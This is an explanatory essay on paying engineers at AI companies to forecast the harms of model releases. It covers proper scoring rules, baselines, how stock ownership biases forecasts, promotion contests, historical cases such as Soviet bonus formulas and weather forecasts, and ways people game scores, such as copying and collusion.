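The last formula is not proper, although it is easy to understand. If the old rate was 10 and an engineer thinks the new one will probably be higher, a report of 10.1 beats the baseline whenever the rate rises noticeably, while a report of 30 beats it only if the rate exceeds 20. The weighted likelihood score is probably the best of the five, because it stays proper and anyone can see from the weights which harms the company cares about.

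### Choosing the baseline

Forecasters usually express skill as a percentage improvement on a baseline, which means dividing their own score by the baseline's. Even under a proper scoring rule, this division can mean that an honest forecast no longer gets the best expected score. Suppose the baseline for an incident is 10% and an engineer believes the risk is 20%. The baseline's Brier score will be 0.81 if the incident happens and 0.01 if it does not, so division makes errors count 81 times as much when the incident does not happen. The engineer then gets the best expected score by reporting 0.3% instead of 20%. Dividing totals over many questions reduces the distortion, but subtracting the engineer's score from the baseline's avoids it, because the engineer's report cannot change the baseline's score.

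The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. OpenAI's older test also produced estimates for nine of the 20 categories. On those nine, the team beats the previous model's rates by 2.8 points and the older test's estimates by 54.9. A company that paid by the point would owe the team almost 20 times as much if it used the older test as the baseline instead of the previous model's rates.

A mistake in the baseline can distort the score just as much. The typing error that Williams and colleagues found in one old rate made a difference of 221 points, enough to turn the team's loss of 65 into a win of 156. The company should publish the baseline before anyone makes a forecast, and someone with no financial stake in the result should check it against the original data.

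It also helps to know why a forecaster beat the baseline. Dimitriadis and Puke split an average score into three parts:

**score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty**

Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate high outcomes from low ones, and uncertainty measures how hard the outcomes were to predict. In data on American share prices, a model that used detailed trading information scored 1.78, where lower is better, and a simpler model scored 2.52. The detailed model had slightly worse miscalibration (0.03 against almost zero) but much better discrimination (6.73 against 5.95). It also failed a standard calibration test that the simpler model passed, despite its better score. A company should therefore base payment on the whole score and use the parts as feedback. For example, an engineer who discriminates well but always forecasts too low can easily correct the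 error.

### Paying for the work behind a forecast

Proper rules all reward honesty, but they differ in how much they reward a forecaster for finding out more. A chapter of Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) covers an index that compares rules by this incentive. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) studies which proper rule gives a forecaster the strongest reason to investigate when payments have an upper limit.

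An engineer answers a yes-or-no question by betting on whether the risk is higher or lower than everyone already believes. Suppose everyone believes the risk is 2% and the largest possible bonus is $10,000. An engineer who says "higher" receives $10,000 if the harm happens and nothing otherwise. One who says "lower" receives $204 if it does not happen. For an engineer who does no further work, either bet is worth $200 on average.

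Suppose a week of testing has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that raises the risk to 10%, and otherwise shows that the risk is practically zero. Engineers who run the tests and bet accordingly earn $363 on average, $163 more than they would without testing. Under a Brier score with the same $10,000 limit, testing would earn them an extra $16 on average.

Few boards would agree to pay $10,000 only when a disaster happens, so the company can add $9,796 to every payment it makes when no harm occurs. "Lower" then pays $10,000 if no harm occurs and nothing if it does, while "higher" pays $9,796 if no harm occurs and $10,000 if it does. The report doesn't affect the added sum, so the testing is still worth $163 to someone who cares only about average pay. Liu and Saona find that when both versions are adjusted in the same way for risk aversion, this one gives risk-averse people a stronger incentive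 than the original. It is also much more expensive, since the company almost always pays at least $9,796.

The rarer the harm, the larger the maximum bonus needed to make the effort of forecasting it worthwhile. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) gives a formula for a single task, which applies when the event starts at even odds. The maximum bonus must be at least twice the cost of the effort, divided by the chance that the effort reveals the answer. If a test takes $300 worth of an engineer's effort and has a 60% chance of settling the question, the maximum must be at least $1,000. For a harm with an initial probability of 2%, the same reasoning gives $25,000.

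The company also has to know what engineers believe before they start. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, note that a reward that works well at one belief can work badly at another, and that beliefs drift as someone searches without finding anything. They show that one final report is still enough if a discovery would settle the question, or if only one kind of discovery is possible, such as a warning sign. A search for a security flaw often fits the second case. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) studies a designer who does not know how much the forecaster can learn and chooses the rule that performs best in the worst case.

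These bets are only weakly proper, meaning that an honest report is never worse than another but isn't always better. Any report above 2% pays the same, so an engineer who believes the risk is 10% may report 3% or 90%. Managers need a more accurate estimate to decide whether to launch.

A company can keep the number and still direct effort toward tests that could change its decision. Waghmare and Ziegel mention earlier proposals to fit a proper rule to the decision maker's costs. Suppose executives will delay a launch if the risk exceeds 5%. The company can move the dividing line of the bet from 2% to 5%, which raises the payment for a correct "lower" to $526. The week of testing is then worth $105 to the engineer, because it might push the estimate past 5%. A test that could only move the estimate between 1% and 4% would be worth nothing, since it could not change the decision.

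The sum of two proper rules is also proper, because the same honest report is best under both. The company could therefore base most of the bonus on the logarithmic score and the rest on the 5% bet. Engineers would then have a reason to report an exact probability and an extra reason to run the tests that could delay the launch.

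## Turning scores into pay and promotion

The simplest contract pays an engineer a fixed sum plus a multiple of their improvement on the baseline:

**bonus = fixed sum + scale × (baseline's Brier score − engineer's Brier score)**

The Brier score is proper, so an engineer who cares only about average pay does best under this contract by reporting honestly. Suppose the baseline forecast of an incident is 10%, the scale is $10,000 and the fixed sum is zero. An engineer who forecasts 20% gains $1,700 if the incident happens and owes the company $300 if it does not.

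Few companies would collect the $300. If the company instead treats every negative bonus as zero, it gives engineers a reason to exaggerate. An engineer who agrees with the baseline's 10% earns nothing by saying so. By reporting 100%, the same engineer would mislead managers into thinking an incident was certain, but would earn $8,100 if it happened and lose nothing if it didn't. At a 10% chance, that averages $810.

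Jensen (2003) argues that purely linear pay formulas give people no reason to lie or withhold information. Setting a minimum bonus of zero makes the formula nonlinear. The company can keep it linear by making the fixed sum so large that no forecast can push the bonus below zero. In this example the fixed sum would have to be $9,900, which could come out of bonuses the company already pays.

Risk aversion is harder to remove. The cautious analyst in Liu and Saona's example preferred to report 50% despite believing 75%. A company can avoid this by holding a lottery for one prize of, say, $20,000, with the chance of winning set at 1 minus the Brier score. The analyst has an 81.25% chance of winning by reporting honestly and a 75% chance by reporting 50%. Even a very cautious analyst who wants the prize will prefer the larger chance. But an engineer with an excellent Brier score of 0.05 would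 still lose the lottery one time in twenty, and would probably resent it. Most companies would do better to spread an ordinary bonus over many questions.

The stakes may also be too small to notice. With a scale of $10,000, a report 5 percentage points away from the engineer's true belief costs the engineer $25 on average. An engineer with a $400,000 salary earns about $200 an hour, so $25 is less than eight minutes' pay. The scale would have to be $80,000 for correcting an error of that size to be worth an hour's work.

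### Forecasters who own shares

The bonus also has to compete with the engineer's other pay. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, gives that average for about 4,000 employees in 2025. Suppose that forecasting certain harm would cost the forecaster 1% of this sum, or $15,000, because the company would delay a launch and its shares would lose value. Suppose also that the cost is proportional to the reported probability, so that a forecast of 10% costs $1,500. An engineer who believes the risk is *p* then chooses the report *r* that minimises

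**B × (r − p)² + 15,000 × r**

where *B* is the scale of the bonus. The best report is

**r = p − 15,000 / (2B)**

With a scale of $50,000, the engineer reports a risk 15 percentage points lower than they believe it is. Anyone who believes the risk is 15% or less reports zero, and most serious harms are less likely than that. To reduce the error to 1 point, the company would need a scale of $750,000, which is half the average stock award.

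The 1% is an assumption. The true figure depends on how much one person's forecast affects the launch decision. If executives look at the average of thirty forecasts, each engineer has a thirtieth of the influence and a stake of $500 instead of $15,000. With a scale of $50,000, each then reports only half a percentage point too low. Averaging costs much less than a huge bonus, and it works as long as the thirty engineers don't agree on their answers beforehand.

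Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, showed how to pay an expert who has a stake in the decision that follows a forecast. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proved that honesty is always the forecaster's best choice only if the mayor pays a proper score and subtracts whatever the forecaster gains from her decision.

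A company could do this by paying each forecaster $15,000 whenever it delays a launch. The payment replaces the $15,000 that the forecaster's shares lose, so the forecaster gains or loses money from the report only through its accuracy score. The company has to promise the payment in advance, but it doesn't have to reveal what level of risk would cause a delay. Paying thirty forecasters would cost $450,000 per delay. Boutilier also advises decision makers to choose experts who have little at stake or who want the same decisions as they do.

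In practice the company will know each engineer's stake only roughly. Suppose the stake is between $10,000 and $15,000, the company pays the engineer $10,000 for a delay, and executives delay any launch with a reported risk above 5%. An engineer may still gain up to $5,000 from getting the launch approved. With a Brier scale of $500,000, an engineer who believes the risk is 15% loses $5,000 on average by reporting 5%. So engineers who believe the risk is between 5% and 15% may report just under 5%, while those who believe it is higher will report honestly.

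Boutilier suggests making the penalty steeper near the level at which the decision changes. The 5% bet described with the scoring rules does this. If the top prize is $100,000, an engineer who believes the risk is 10% would lose about $5,300 on average by betting "lower". Under a Brier score with a $100,000 scale, the same engineer would lose $250 on average by reporting 5%. With the bet, then, only engineers who believe the risk is between 5% and about 10% would be tempted to understate it.

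### Paying forecasters in cash

Companies could avoid most of this arithmetic by paying risk assessors in cash instead of stock, so that giving a warning no longer reduces their wealth. Replacing the average stock award for all 4,000 OpenAI employees would cost $6 billion a year, and Fore reports that stock pay already equals about 46% of the company's revenue. Replacing it for 100 full-time testers and risk evaluators would cost $150 million a year, which a company of that size could raise.

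One objection is that shares make a warning more credible. When someone with $1.5 million in stock recommends a delay, colleagues can see that the person making the recommendation stands to lose money. Evaluators who are paid like everyone else may also seem more like colleagues than inspectors, which makes their unwelcome decisions easier to accept. These points are reasonable, but a company manages risk poorly if it believes its evaluators' estimates only after they prove their loyalty. Forecast-based pay also lets evaluators earn credibility through a record of accurate forecasts, which is better evidence than a willingness to lose money.

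A more extreme proposal is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then pay an enormous prize. That would exclude anyone who can't live for years without a salary, and those who accepted might depend on money from people with a stake in the answer.

Paying in cash doesn't remove the conflict entirely, because employees keep the shares they already have. It's also hard to replace stock with cash for the engineers who build the model, and they are most of the people a forecasting scheme would ask. A company could instead convert half of their stock each year into a forecast bonus. On the earlier assumptions, this would halve each engineer's stake to $7,500 and fund a scale of $750,000, so their forecasts would be only half a point too low. A cheaper arrangement is to pay dedicated evaluators in cash, let engineers keep their shares, and use the average of the engineers'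 forecasts.

### How many questions it takes to recognise skill

Even when everyone reports honestly, scores contain a great deal of luck. Suppose the true chance of a harm is *p*, one forecaster always reports *p*, and another is always wrong by *g*. The usual test for treating a difference as more than luck is that it should be at least two standard errors. For the expected difference in Brier scores to reach that size, the number of independent questions has to be

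**questions needed = 16 × p × (1 − p) / g²**

If the truth is 2% and the second forecaster says 4%, the formula gives about 780 questions. The logarithmic score needs more, about 990. With six questions for each release and four releases a year, a company would need more than thirty years. After one year, the forecaster who says 4% has a 38% chance of having the better Brier score, which is the chance that at least one of the 24 harms occurs.

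Large errors on common events take less time to detect. If the true probability is 30% and someone forecasts 50%, detecting the error takes 84 questions, or three and a half years of releases.

An annual review therefore can't identify who is good at forecasting rare harms, although it can catch someone who is badly wrong about common ones. A bonus based on a proper score still gives an engineer the right incentive on average, even if this year's payment depends mostly on luck. But a manager who concludes from one year's score that the engineer has poor judgement will often be mistaken. Reviews should use a running average over several years and rely mainly on questions about rates, where one answer can summarise millions of responses.

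Combining a team's scores helps only when the questions concern different products. If ten engineers answer the same 24 questions, the company has 240 forecasts but only 24 outcomes, and one unexpected incident worsens the score of everyone who gave it a low probability. A division with ten products would have 240 questions a year and could reach 780 in a little over three years, if the outcomes were independent.

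Team scores also weaken each member's incentive. In a team of ten that shares its bonus equally, an engineer who improves the joint forecast gets a tenth of the reward. But a shared bonus gives members a reason to tell one another what they know. That makes joint forecasts attractive for rare harms, where individual scores are mostly luck anyway. Individual forecasts make more sense for the rates of common harms.

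### Why promotion contests reward extreme forecasts

A promotion is a contest, because a company with one vacancy can promote only one person. Suppose ten engineers forecast a rare harm for the same twenty releases, and the company promotes the one with the best total Brier score. All ten correctly believe that each release has a 2% chance of causing the harm. If they all forecast 2% and the company breaks the tie at random, each has a 10% chance of promotion.

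An engineer who instead reports 0.1% every time wins outright if no harm occurs, which has a 67% chance of happening. The engineer's expected score is worse than an honest colleague's, but finishing second is worth no more than finishing tenth. Once a few colleagues do the same, another engineer can report 5% and beat them all if at least one harm occurs. The managers then receive forecasts of 0.1% and 5% from people who all believe 2%.

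*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) found that forecasters who want to beat one another report more extreme probabilities than they believe, even under a proper scoring rule.

Witkowski and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. The company awards one point for each question by lottery, and the candidate with the most points wins the contest. If a good score is close to 1 and a bad one close to 0, a candidate's chance of getting the point is

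**chance = (1 + own score − average of the others' scores) / number of candidates**

Candidates can't affect the others' scores, so they get the best chance of each point by reporting honestly. If the questions are independent, honesty also gives them the best chance of winning the contest. But the lotteries add luck to a contest where luck already matters a lot. If the score is 1 minus the Brier score, a candidate with a Brier score of 0.04 among nine others who average 0.09 has a 10.5% chance of each point, barely better than the 10% of an equal share. The method would need far more questions than a promotion committee has.

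The same formula works much better for money. A company with $200,000 to divide among ten engineers can multiply each person's chance under the formula by the whole pool. The engineer in the example receives $21,000, compared with $20,000 under an equal split. The payments always add up to $200,000, and nobody gains by reporting an extreme forecast to win first place. A company that divides its bonus pool by rank could switch to this formula without spending more.

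Companies should avoid ranking people by score when deciding promotions. A committee can instead read several years of an engineer's forecasts and the reasons the engineer gave at the time, and treat them as one piece of evidence among many.

### Optimism and stock analysts' careers

Committees may also reward something other than accuracy. The best evidence comes from stock analysts, who publish earnings forecasts that anyone can check, but whose employers may profit from optimism. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage firms from 1983 to 2000. They had no data on pay, so they measured success by whether analysts moved to more or less prestigious firms.

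Extremely accurate stock analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up to a more prestigious firm, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were often more optimistic than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more when analysts covered companies whose shares their own employer was helping to sell. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock boom of the late 1990s.

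Hong and Kubik found a similar but weaker pattern in how firms assigned analysts to the most important stocks. They did not run an experiment, so employers may have favored optimistic analysts for other qualities. Still, their explanation is plausible: optimistic forecasts help sell shares, which brings in commissions and investment banking business.

Employees may also bias their forecasts to please a future employer. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* found that analysts who covered banks began the year more optimistic, and ended it more pessimistic, about a bank that might hire them. A low final forecast is easier for the bank to beat. They did not do this for banks unlikely to hire them. Analysts with more biased forecasts were more likely to move to a bank with a higher reputation. The paper also reports that the pattern grew stronger after the Global Settlement, a legal agreement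 which it treats as an outside shock to analysts' careers.

AI engineers also move between rival companies, and a reputation for delaying launches may not help them. A forecast bonus of a few thousand dollars will not outweigh engineers' belief that optimists get promoted. A company could apply Hong and Kubik's method to its own records by comparing the promotion rates of optimistic and pessimistic engineers who were equally accurate.

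### Sales quotas and Soviet plans

Companies and governments have tied pay to forecasts before, mostly forecasts of sales and output. Their problem was that a factory manager or salesperson who expects a bonus for beating a target has a reason to ask for a low one. In 1971 the Soviet Union introduced a formula meant to prevent this, which Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed five years later. Planners first gave a factory a tentative target and a tentative bonus. The factory then chose its own target, and its bonus was

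**bonus = tentative bonus + b × (own target − tentative target) + a × (output − own target)**

if output reached the factory's own target. If output fell short, a larger rate, *c*, replaced *a*. The formula works when *a* is smaller than *b* and *b* is smaller than *c*. Soviet rules required *a* to be at least 30% below *b*, and *c* at least 30% above it.

Suppose the tentative target is 100 tonnes, the tentative bonus is 1,000 roubles, and *a*, *b* and *c* are 7, 10 and 13 roubles a tonne. The manager knows the factory can produce 120 tonnes.

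| Target the manager chooses | Output | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 1,140 roubles |
| 120 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 1,200 roubles |
| 140 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 1,140 roubles |

The manager does best by telling the truth. Weitzman showed that when output is uncertain, the best target is the one the factory has a (c − b) / (c − a) chance of reaching. With these rates the chance is one half, so the manager reports the median. Cautious managers choose lower targets.

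At about the same time, IBM used a very similar formula to pay its sales staff in Brazil. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005) describes the scheme, which Gonik designed and reported in 1978. Salespeople forecast their own sales, earned most if the forecast was exact, and always earned more by selling more. Gonik reported that it worked well, but he was judging his own design. In Chen's model, the company made more profit by instead letting salespeople choose from a menu of simple contracts, each with a fixed salary and a commission rate. Salespeople who expect a good year pick a higher commission, so the company can infer what they expect from the contract they choose.

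These formulas mix forecast-based and outcome-based pay, so they could reward an engineer who forecast 40 false reports per 100,000 and then found a way to cut the rate to 10. Suppose the tentative rate is 40, and the Soviet formula pays $100 for each point the forecast is below that rate, adds $70 for each point the actual rate is below the forecast, and deducts $130 for each point it is above. That engineer earns an extra $2,100 for the fix, while one who had planned the fix and forecast 10 would earn $3,000. The company can also change the penalty to get a different estimate. At $130, the engineer's best forecast is their median estimate. At $370, it is a rate they believe they have a 90% chance of staying within, which managers who worry about surges may find more useful.

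Somebody other than the engineer has to count the cases, as with any outcome payment. The formula also has a ratchet problem. If planners raise the next target after a good year, factories hold back output. Likewise, if the company resets the tentative rate to 10 after the fix, the engineer loses $3,000 at every later release. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) extends Weitzman's analysis to targets that planners adjust after seeing results. A company can reduce the problem by keeping the tentative rate fixed for several releases.

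Nobody seems to have good evidence that the Soviet formula improved planning. Weitzman called it a clever innovation but mentioned reports that some factories had trouble understanding or applying it. Grigoriadis wrote in lecture slides that letting factories propose their own targets did not work in practice.

### Tests in laboratories and at a drug company

Experiments with such formulas have given mixed results. Participants usually did a simple task and set their own production targets, and researchers measured how far they understated what they could produce. *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack* (Stevens, 2002) reports that in one experiment, a truth-inducing formula reduced understatement only when managers did not know what participants could do. In another, it worked only for participants who were neutral about risk. A third found that a minimum target based on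 past performance worked as well as the formula.

Participants were also more honest than their pay encouraged them to be. In one experiment, they would have earned the most by setting a target of zero, but their average target was 80% of what they expected to produce. Stevens's own participants worried less about their reputation when the manager couldn't check their targets, but their ethical concerns did not weaken. An AI company may therefore get fairly honest forecasts for a modest bonus, especially if managers look at the results.

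*Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, 2017) describes how product managers at a large drug company exaggerated expected demand so that they would never run out of stock. In January 2010, one national sales unit began to pay them partly for accuracy. The incentive was very modest. The new target determined 6% of their variable pay, which was 12% of their salary, so less than 1% of salary was at stake. For an engineer on $400,000, the same share would be $2,880.

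| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Forecasts that were too high, before | Forecasts that were too high, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 55.2% | 62.6% | 68.6% | 55.4% |
| Prescription medicines | 71.0% | 72.2% | 58.0% | 52.6% |

Scheele had no comparison group, and other changes may have affected the results. The share of exaggerated forecasts had already fallen to 61.1% for consumer products and 48.6% for prescription medicines in the six months between the announcement and the change in pay. Attention from managers may therefore have mattered more than money. One head of product management thought so, saying staff disliked having to tell a superior they had missed a target.

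Scheele, Thonemann and Slikker (2017) used laboratory experiments to design penalties that led to truthful forecasts. According to the University of Cologne, the best penalties were heavier for forecasts that were too high than for those that were too low. They worked because the salespeople in the experiments had a reason to exaggerate. AI engineers with shares have a reason to underestimate harm, so their penalty would have to be heavier for forecasts that are too low. But a company would have to know the size of each engineer's stake to choose the right penalty, and the penalty would lead an engineer with no shares to exaggerate the harm. A payment for delayed launches also requires an estimate of the stake, but the company can set the payment at zero for people without shares and use the same scoring rule for everyone.

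### Late payments and people who leave

Most of the six sample questions settle within 180 days, so forecasters would wait far less time than senior bankers do for deferred bonuses. But the Indian loan officers responded much less to incentives when payment was delayed by three months. The company should therefore pay for each question as soon as the period for objections ends, rather than in an annual bonus.

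When questions take longer to settle, more engineers leave before they are paid. Suppose 20% of engineers leave each year and lose any unpaid bonus. An engineer then has a 64% chance of still being there when a two-year question settles, so a scale of $50,000 is worth only $32,000 to them. If they would keep their shares after leaving, the shares lead them to report 23 points too low instead of 15.

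Dismissals can distort forecasts even more directly. Suppose an engineer thinks a serious incident has a 20% chance of happening, and expects the company to respond to one by dismissing half the team and cancelling their bonuses. The engineer is then less likely to receive a bonus for the forecast if the incident happens, so the forecast that maximizes their expected bonus falls from 20% to about 11%.

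The company can solve both problems by still paying people who have left for any reason, unless they tampered with the evidence. Stock units reward people for staying, but an engineer finishes forecasting by the deadline. For questions that take a long time to resolve, the company can put the maximum bonus into a separate account, add interest, and divide the money when the answer is known.

A company can't postpone promotions the way it can postpone pay. A promotion committee should therefore ignore every forecast whose outcome is not yet known, because an engineer who forecast almost no risk will look right until an incident happens.

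## Strategic pessimism and other ways to game the scores

Under a proper scoring rule, engineers lose money on average if they predict disaster every time to protect themselves, as critics of forecast-based pay commonly worry they will. Suppose an engineer believes a break-in has a 2% chance but writes 17%. If the company deducts $10,000 times the Brier score, the exaggeration costs the engineer $225 on average, or $5,400 a year over 24 such questions. Under the logarithmic score, scaled as before, it costs $433 a question.

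Small exaggerations are much cheaper. Writing 5% instead of 2% costs only $9 under the Brier score, so even mild pressure from elsewhere can make it worthwhile. Engineers then return to strategic pessimism, reporting a higher probability of harm than they believe, because an error in that direction hurts them less, either under the formula or in the eyes of their managers.

### Punishing missed harms more heavily

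Multiplying the Brier penalty by *w* when harm happens leads engineers to overstate the risk, as the discussion of severity weights showed. To see why, take an engineer who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*. The expected penalty is

**w × p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²**

Raising *q* slightly shrinks the first term at a rate of 2wp(1 − q) and increases the second at a rate of 2(1 − p)q. The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives the formula stated there:

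**q = w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)**

If *w* is 10, a believed 2% becomes a reported 17%, and a believed 10% becomes 53%.

Chan warned of strategic pessimism in his proposal for prediction evaluations. Underestimating what a model can do may harm society more than overestimating it, so a regulator might punish underestimates more. But that would give developers a strong incentive to overestimate. Chan suggested that the regulator could grade the reasoning behind a prediction as well as the number, or could look for developers who consistently overestimate and penalise them.

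Grading the reasoning behind forecasts would expose an engineer who writes 17% "to be safe" and cites no test result. But this has the same weakness as conduct-based pay, because engineers can learn to write persuasive explanations. Penalising consistent overestimation requires a lot of data when harms are rare, and an engineer can evade the penalty by exaggerating grave harms and understating trivial ones until the average looks right.

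A simpler solution, which Karger and colleagues recommend, is to keep the score symmetric and be cautious in the launch decision instead. Suppose a company thinks missing a harm is ten times as bad as delaying a safe launch. It should then delay whenever the risk exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. Under a tenfold penalty, an engineer who believes the risk is one in eleven reports 50%. Delaying above an honest 9% therefore stops the same launches as delaying above an inflated 50%, so the unequal penalty makes the company no safer.

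A scoring formula can also penalize errors unequally by accident. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this problem on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that averages each person's daily scores over the time a question stays open. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. The first two weeks determine the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. Errors in those weeks therefore count 26 times as much when the event happens, so someone who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74%.

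A company would make the same mistake if it averaged daily forecasts of a break-in only up to the day of the break-in. It can avoid this by dividing by the question's full planned length, even when the question closes early. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw during a forecasting programme run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, but that the other participants voted not to correct it.

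### Blame that the formula leaves out

After a disaster, managers ask who failed to predict it, but they rarely investigate predictions of disasters that never came. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes how always predicting a catastrophe is a winning strategy if people check forecasts only after catastrophes.

Honest forecasters also look bad under such reviews. Suppose an engineer gives each of 100 harms a 10% chance and ten of them happen. The engineer is perfectly calibrated, but a manager who reads only the ten forecasts that preceded a harm will see "10%" each time and think the engineer was complacent. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes this point about forecast evaluation in general. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites two recent scientific studies that made the same mistake by scoring forecasts only when extreme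 weather occurred, so false alarms didn't lower the scores.

Blame works like a larger *w*. Suppose an engineer's bonus falls by $10,000 times the Brier score, and the engineer expects a missed harm to cost another $90,000 times the score in lost raises and promotions. Together these make *w* equal to 10, so an engineer who believes the risk is 2% reports 17%, even though the company's formula is proper. Raising the bonus multiplier from $10,000 to $90,000 would reduce *w* to 2 and the report to about 4%. Changing how incidents are reviewed is cheaper. Reviewers should collect every forecast that gave a similar probability, including those where nothing happened, and check whether harm followed about as often as the forecasts implied.

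Engineers who own company shares have the opposite incentive, to understate harm. The two incentives might cancel out for some people, but a company can't rely on that.

### Rain forecasts and inflation forecasts

Weather forecasters provide the best-known case of apparent pessimism. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked about 169,000 forecasts for 42 places in the United States. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts gave an average 23.2% chance of rain, but it rained 18.0% of the time. The gap was wider from April to September, at 26.2% against 17.6%. The channel forecast a 20% chance of rain on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on 5.5% of them.

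Bickel and Kim suggest that software may have inflated the low forecasts. The channel's forecasters didn't set the probabilities directly. They changed a verbal forecast, such as "partly cloudy", and a program made the smallest adjustment to the numbers that would fit the new words. Any chance below 30% counted as dry, so 20% fit a dry forecast as well as 5% did. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Fear of blame is a more obvious explanation, since people caught without an umbrella complain more than people who carried one for nothing. By the formula above, someone who believes the chance of rain is 5.5% but reports 20% acts as if a missed shower were about 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

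The bias was also much smaller in later data. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from three providers. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts for the warm season were too high by 0.6 percentage points on average, compared with 6.4 in the earlier study. The National Weather Service, a government agency, understated the chance of rain. Its three-day warm-season forecasts averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time, although the researchers counted a blank forecast as 0%. There was clearer evidence that the Weather Channel adjusted its numbers to suit its audience. It deliberately avoided forecasting 50% because it believed viewers would take that as an admission of ignorance.

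Staff at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, showed a similar pattern. Capistrán Carmona (2005), in *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, found that they overpredicted inflation by about half a percentage point after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, as if an underestimate were four times as bad as an overestimate. Before Volcker, they had underpredicted it. Earlier researchers pooled the two periods and found no bias, because the errors cancelled out. A company that averages an engineer's errors over all kinds of harm could miss a bias in the same way.

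A biased record of forecasts is not enough to show why the forecaster was biased. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested 108 professional forecasters of American economic growth. Under the usual assumption that errors in both directions are equally bad, 29 failed a test for bias at the 5% level. When the researchers allowed one kind of error to be worse than the other, about 5% failed a test of whether they used information rationally, which is what chance alone would produce. The standard test cannot distinguish a forecaster who reasons badly from one who reasons well and fears one kind of error more. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, add a third explanation. The best forecast can be biased even if errors in both directions are equally bad, when forecasts influence policy and the forecaster is unsure how policymakers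 will react. To establish motive, a company needs evidence other than the forecasts and outcomes.

### Choosing questions, copying and splitting

Engineers can also improve their scores without misreporting any belief. If a company rewards the average Brier score and lets people skip questions, engineers do best by answering only the easy ones. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone with an average of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. An honest forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, which would worsen that average. The company would then lose forecasts of the harms it is least sure about.

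If people are skipping hard questions to protect their average score, few will answer the questions whose baseline is neither very low nor very high. The company can require everyone to answer a short list of questions. It can also fill in the baseline for any blank and pay for total improvement on the baseline instead of the average score, so that a blank neither raises nor lowers the payment.

Copying is profitable when the company compares engineers with one another. Suppose three engineers forecast 40%, 50% and 90%, and a fourth, who knows nothing about the question, sees their forecasts and submits the average, 60%. The fourth engineer's Brier score will be 0.047 better than the average of the other three, whether or not the harm happens. The formula for sharing out a bonus pool among colleagues also has this weakness, because it rewards beating their average score. One of the two authors,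 a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, another public forecasting site, estimated that someone could reach the top 100 there within months by copying the crowd's median without any thought.

Engineers who copy forecasts tend to submit late, with a number close to a respected colleague's. A company can prevent most copying by collecting sealed forecasts with a common deadline and scoring them against a fixed baseline. Copying the baseline is harmless when an engineer has nothing to add, but a high share of forecasts that copy it suggests that the company is paying bonuses without getting any work in return.

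Scoring engineers against their colleagues also discourages them from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that half of Metaculus's top ten forecasters had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster said they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that they were better off not sharing. Scoring a group's joint forecast removes this incentive to withhold information.

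An engineer can be paid several times for the same insight by splitting one question into many similar ones. Suppose the baseline gives a 10% chance that a misbehaviour will exceed 20 cases per 100,000, and an engineer correctly believes the chance is 30%. With a scale of $10,000, the engineer earns $400 on average for knowing this. If the engineer can get the company to add questions with thresholds of 21, 22 and so on up to 29, the same knowledge earns nearly $4,000. Questions that always settle the same way are the sign of splitting. The company should give each underlying harm one fixed weight and divide it among all the questions about that harm.

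### Collusion

The engineers who believe 40%, 50% and 90% can do better still by agreeing to all write 60%. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, use these numbers to show that the group's total score improves by 0.14 whatever happens. At $10,000 per point, the engineers would have an extra $1,400 to share. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) shows that strictly proper rules allow such deals when forecasters disagree and can cooperate.

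The average forecast is still 60%, but the company never learns that one engineer believed 90%, and that engineer may have seen something the others hadn't. The company also can't work out which engineer forecasts best. It can't trust the average either, because the three would make a guaranteed profit by agreeing on any number from about 55% to 63%.

Neyman and Roughgarden found a payment rule that removes the certain profit. In its simplest form, which works if nobody may report exactly 0% or 100%, each of *m* forecasters receives

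**payment = (m − 1)² × Brier score of the others' average forecast − own Brier score**

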